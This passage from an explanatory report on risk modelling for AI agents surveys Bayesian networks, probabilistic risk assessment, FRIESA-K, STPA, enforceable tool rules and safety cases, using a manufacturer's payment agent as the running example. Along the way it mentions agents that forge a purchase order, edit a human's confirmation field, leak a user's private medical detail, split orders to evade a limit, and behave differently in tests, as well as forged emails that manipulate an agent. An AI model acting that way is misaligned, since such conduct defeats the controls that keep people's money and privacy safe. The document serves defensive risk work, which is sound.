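Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that some FAIR-style models assume their factors are independent. Avoiding this assumption takes work because any pair of factors might be related, and a model with five factors has ten pairs, while a model with ten factors has 45. They add that cybersecurity frameworks such as FAIR assume human attackers with fairly stable habits.

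### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each effect has a table giving its probability for every combination of its causes. For the payee check, an arrow would run from "the checker shares the agent's blind spots" to "the checker misses the error".

If the manager gives the shared blind spots a probability of 30%, the average miss rate is 18.5% and the exposure is about $178,000. Suppose a clerk then runs the checker on ten of the agent's past mistakes, and the checker misses three. That result is about 11 times as likely at a 50% miss rate as at 5%, so by Bayes' rule the probability of shared blind spots rises to 83% and the exposure to about $405,000.

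The manager could do that sum without a network, but a network becomes useful when several entries share a cause. If the bookkeeping agent that reconciles the accounts runs on the same model, the three misses are also a reason to trust its work less, and the network adjusts both estimates together. In an ordinary register, someone has to remember to change the other entry.

Jackson and colleagues describe several limits. The arrows in a standard network cannot form a loop, so it cannot easily represent agents that keep reacting to one another, as a pricing agent and an inventory agent might. The tables also grow quickly. A yes-or-no event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 rows, and somebody has to supply a probability for each row, usually without much data.

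### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace combine such tools in probabilistic risk assessment. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) revises the method for general-purpose AI systems and the harm they might do to society. Engineers can usually estimate how often a power grid will fail from the failure rates of its parts, but a neural network has no comparable parts, and an AI system may fail in ways no one has anticipated.

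Assessors therefore work through a list of the system's capabilities, knowledge, ways of acting on its surroundings, and the areas of life it could affect. For each item, they build a chain of events, working forward from the system or backward from a harm, and estimate the probability of each step given the steps before it. They look for harm from competence as well as incompetence. At the manufacturer, misreading an amount would be incompetence, but the false purchase order for the courier took competence because the agent found an effective way to clear an invoice.

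Assessors use broad bands to avoid false precision, with six levels of severity and nine of likelihood, most of them spanning a factor of ten. The uncertainty grows with each step in a chain. If each of three steps has a probability between 1% and 10%, the probability of the whole chain could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000.

The last step of the method is a risk matrix that converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. This ranking is as coarse as any other matrix's, but the method also requires assessors to log their evidence, their assumptions and how much the result would change if an assumption were wrong. A reader who doubts a score of 6 can then look up where it came from.

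When assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons, the method takes the highest well-justified estimate, and the headline figure is the highest level of any scenario. This prevents averaging from hiding a possible catastrophe. But a company that used a best guess for its fire risk and the highest well-justified estimate for its agent risk could not rank the two fairly. A system with one scenario at level 6 would also get the same headline figure as a system with 30 scenarios at that level.

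### What fuller models cannot supply

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* draws on a workshop with 22 experts, and its coauthors include Wisakanto and other people who build these models. The paper acknowledges that there is no agreement on which kind of model suits which kind of risk. A model covers only the scenarios that somebody chose, so its total may be only a lower bound. Extra detail can create "a false sense of accuracy" when the data are poor, because each new branch needs another number that nobody has measured.

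Validation is the hardest problem, because nobody can check a model of AI catastrophes against past ones, as insurers check flood models against past floods. Jackson and colleagues are writing about large-scale misuse and loss of control, so the problem applies only partly to the manufacturer. The manufacturer sees about 24 wrong records a year and can check its forecasts of those within months, but it cannot check its estimate of a theft that would bankrupt it.

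The paper suggests building several rough models and checking whether they lead to the same decision. Suppose one control would prevent half of the wrong records and another would recover a quarter of the money after a wrong payment. In a model with a 5% miss rate, the first control saves $24,000 a year and the second saves $12,000. In a model with a 50% miss rate, they save $240,000 and $120,000. The estimated losses differ tenfold, but prevention is the better choice in both models if the two controls cost the same.

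### FRIESA-K and a seven-digit score

Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, try to connect the way an agent fails to a single figure for the remaining risk. They trace a failure through layers of a system, such as its data, decisions and actions, and then apply a formula called FRIESA-K:

risk = (F × R × E × S × A) ÷ K

F is how often the threat arises, R is whether it can reach the system, E is how feasible it is to exploit, S is the severity of the final outcome, and A is how much the damage spreads. K measures the controls:

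K = chance of catastrophe without the controls ÷ chance of catastrophe with them

K is a good idea because it ties "effective" to something a company could measure. If every wrong account would lead to a loss without the payee check, the check has a K of 20 when it misses 5% of them and a K of 2 when it misses 50%. Without the check, the manufacturer would lose 24 × $40,000 = $960,000 a year. Dividing that by 20 gives $48,000, and dividing it by 2 gives $480,000, the same results as the event tree.

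Karim and colleagues apply the formula to a warehouse robot that receives corrupted sensor data and may collide with something. Over 0.75 seconds, the chance of catastrophe with controls is .506 and K is 1.527, so without controls the chance would be about .77. The risk score is 2,563,283. In 5,000 simulated runs, the score averaged 2,553,038 and its 95th percentile was 6,766,279.

The paper states that these scores "are not calibrated to monetary or physical loss units" and are only for comparison. They are large mostly because severity is set at 1.8 million. With a severity of 1.8, the same robot with the same controls would score about 2.56. The formula and the simulation use the same assumed inputs, so their close match is not evidence about real robots. A manager who copied 2,563,283 into a register would rank the robot above almost everything else, but it is far more useful to know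 that the robot has about an even chance of catastrophe with its controls working.

Comparisons between scores also depend on the assumed inputs. A bank's loan agent scores 966,412, partly because its assigned severity is half the robot's. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that experts assigned the values, that the formula treats the factors in the numerator as independent, and that it does not yet cover multiple agents with overlapping controls.

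### Finding hazards without a likelihood

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson developed for safety engineering, treats accidents as failures of control, which may occur even when every part works as designed. It does not estimate how likely a failure is. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to AI systems that learn by trial and error, lists five steps: deciding which losses to prevent, diagramming who controls what and what feedback each controller gets, finding unsafe control actions, working out why those actions might occur, and writing requirements that prevent them.

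An analyst looks for unsafe actions by asking four questions about each action. The answers for the agent's power to release a payment might be these.

| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent fails to take it | A small supplier's invoice is due and the agent never pays it |
| The agent takes it when it should not | It pays an account that nobody has confirmed |
| The agent takes it too early or out of order | It pays before the clerk has telephoned |
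| The agent stops too soon or goes on too long | It keeps paying after a supplier reports missing money |

The analyst then looks for causes. The agent might pay too early because it can edit the field where the clerk records the call. The analyst would then require the payment system to accept a confirmation only from a clerk's account. This requirement is justified without an estimate of how often the agent would edit the field.

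STPA is laborious, so companies may want to give the work to an AI model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool and finds hazards in the tool itself, such as a tampered system description that steers the analysis. STPA also doesn't rank the hazards it lists, so a company with 40 hazards and money for three controls still has to choose which hazards to address.

### From hazards to hard limits

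*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) turns the results of STPA into rules that software can enforce. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and tells a colleague why. No attacker is involved, and each tool works correctly.

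Doshi and colleagues start with what each person affected would want, such as privacy for the user and prompt notice for colleagues. They turn these wants into four kinds of rules. Some block an action, such as sending private details by email. Others require an action, such as notifying everyone after a change. Some let the agent act without asking the user, and the rest make it ask first. Software outside the agent checks every tool call, so the rules hold even if the agent ignores its instructions.

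A program tested a mathematical model of the design by searching every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. It quickly found ways for private data to leak without the rules but found none with the rules in place, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The result applies to the model, not a working product, and depends on someone labeling the private data correctly.

Other industries also rely on limits of this kind. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) report that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the rest. They argue that such guarantees are hard to give for AI because nobody can fully inspect how a model decides. A company can still guarantee some things about an agent by limiting the systems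 around it.

The manufacturer's bank, for example, could refuse to pay more than $100,000 in total into accounts that the company has added or changed in the last 90 days. Only the finance director could reset the limit, after suppliers confirm that earlier payments arrived. A criminal who took over the agent could then steal $100,000 instead of $15 million. Splitting payments, as the stock-buying agent did with its $9,999 orders, would not get around the limit, because it applies to the total.

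### Arguing that a limit holds

The bank's limit works only under certain conditions. A safety case sets these out in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. The manufacturer's main claim would be that no more than $100,000 can go to new or changed accounts before a person intervenes. It might support this by claiming that the bank keeps its own record of when accounts change, that the bank rejects a test payment above the limit, and that the agent cannot reach the finance director's password.

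A reader can challenge each claim separately, which is harder to do with a likelihood of .002. But the argument covers only the conclusion it was written to support. This one does not cover the invoices for returned goods, because the agent pays those into accounts that suppliers have used for years. Both Touzet and colleagues and Jackson and colleagues conclude that safety cases cannot replace risk models, because safety cases are not meant to cover every scenario or to estimate how likely and severe each one is. A risk model can supply evidence for a safety case.

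### What limits cost

Limits also stop legitimate work. Large suppliers sometimes change banks, and the manufacturer's limit would hold up their payments until someone reset it. Doshi and colleagues accept that firm rules will make agents less useful, and they expect developers to choose rules according to the severity and likelihood of the risks. Anyone deciding whether a limit is worth having therefore still has to estimate likelihood.

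However, a rough likelihood may be enough. Suppose the bank's limit delays 60 genuine payments a year, and each delay costs $140 in staff time and late fees, for a total of $8,400. The limit reduces the loss from a theft by $14.9 million, so on average it pays for itself if the chance of the theft is above about 1 in 1,800 a year. The manager's estimate of 1 in 500 could be three times too high without changing the decision. Even below 1 in 1,800, the owners might want the limit because the company could not survive the theft.

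The case for a limit is weaker when the possible loss is small. The company could prevent the wrong prices that cost it $36,000 a year by forbidding its agent to save any change to a supplier's record. But clerks would then have to make every change by hand, and a monthly check already removes most of that loss for $10,000.

### The first entry, rewritten

The original likelihood of 0.2 for the fraudulent email came from the human clerks' record. Suppose the manager learns from the mail system that about ten forged supplier emails reach the agent each year. In a test with 50 such emails, the agent falls for two, or 4%, with a 95% range of about 0.5% to 14%. The expected number of frauds is therefore 0.4 a year, with a range of about 0.05 to 1.4. The bank's limit is already in place, and its cost is recorded in the entry about the theft.

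| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| ID and priority | 14; priority 3, provisional because the range is wide |
| Description | A forged message, by email or any other channel the agent reads, leads the accounts-payable agent to change a supplier's bank details. The company then pays genuine invoices into a fraudster's account. |
| Category | Payment to the wrong party |
| Likelihood | 0.4 a year (0.05 to 1.4), at 10 forged emails a year |
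| Evidence | Weak; criminals may use tricks that the test left out, and the agent may behave differently in tests |
| Time to detection | About a month, when the supplier asks for its money |
| Impact | Up to $100,000, the bank's limit |
| Harm to others | The supplier goes unpaid for a month; the company pays it within two days of finding the fraud |
| Exposure | $40,000 a year ($5,000 to $140,000) |
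| Response | A clerk telephones the supplier on a number that the agent cannot edit, and the payment system blocks the new account until the clerk confirms it; $12,000 a year |
| Residual exposure | $10,000 a year ($1,250 to $35,000), if the call exposes three frauds in four |
| Reopen early if | Suppliers deny two changes in one quarter, or anyone changes the agent's model, tools or permissions |
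| Owner and status | Head of accounts payable; open |
| Risk detail record | Event tree, test results, safety case for the bank's limit |

The call is worth $12,000 a year if the company would otherwise face more than 0.16 frauds a year. The best estimate of 0.4 is well above that, but the bottom of the range is below it. More tests could settle this. If the agent fell for 8 of 200 forged emails, the estimate would still be 0.4, but the range would narrow to about 0.17 to 0.77, and the call would be worth its cost anywhere in that range, at least against the kinds of email tested. If criminals found a trick that fooled both the agent and the clerk every time, all these figures would be wrong, but the bank would still stop paying at $100,000.
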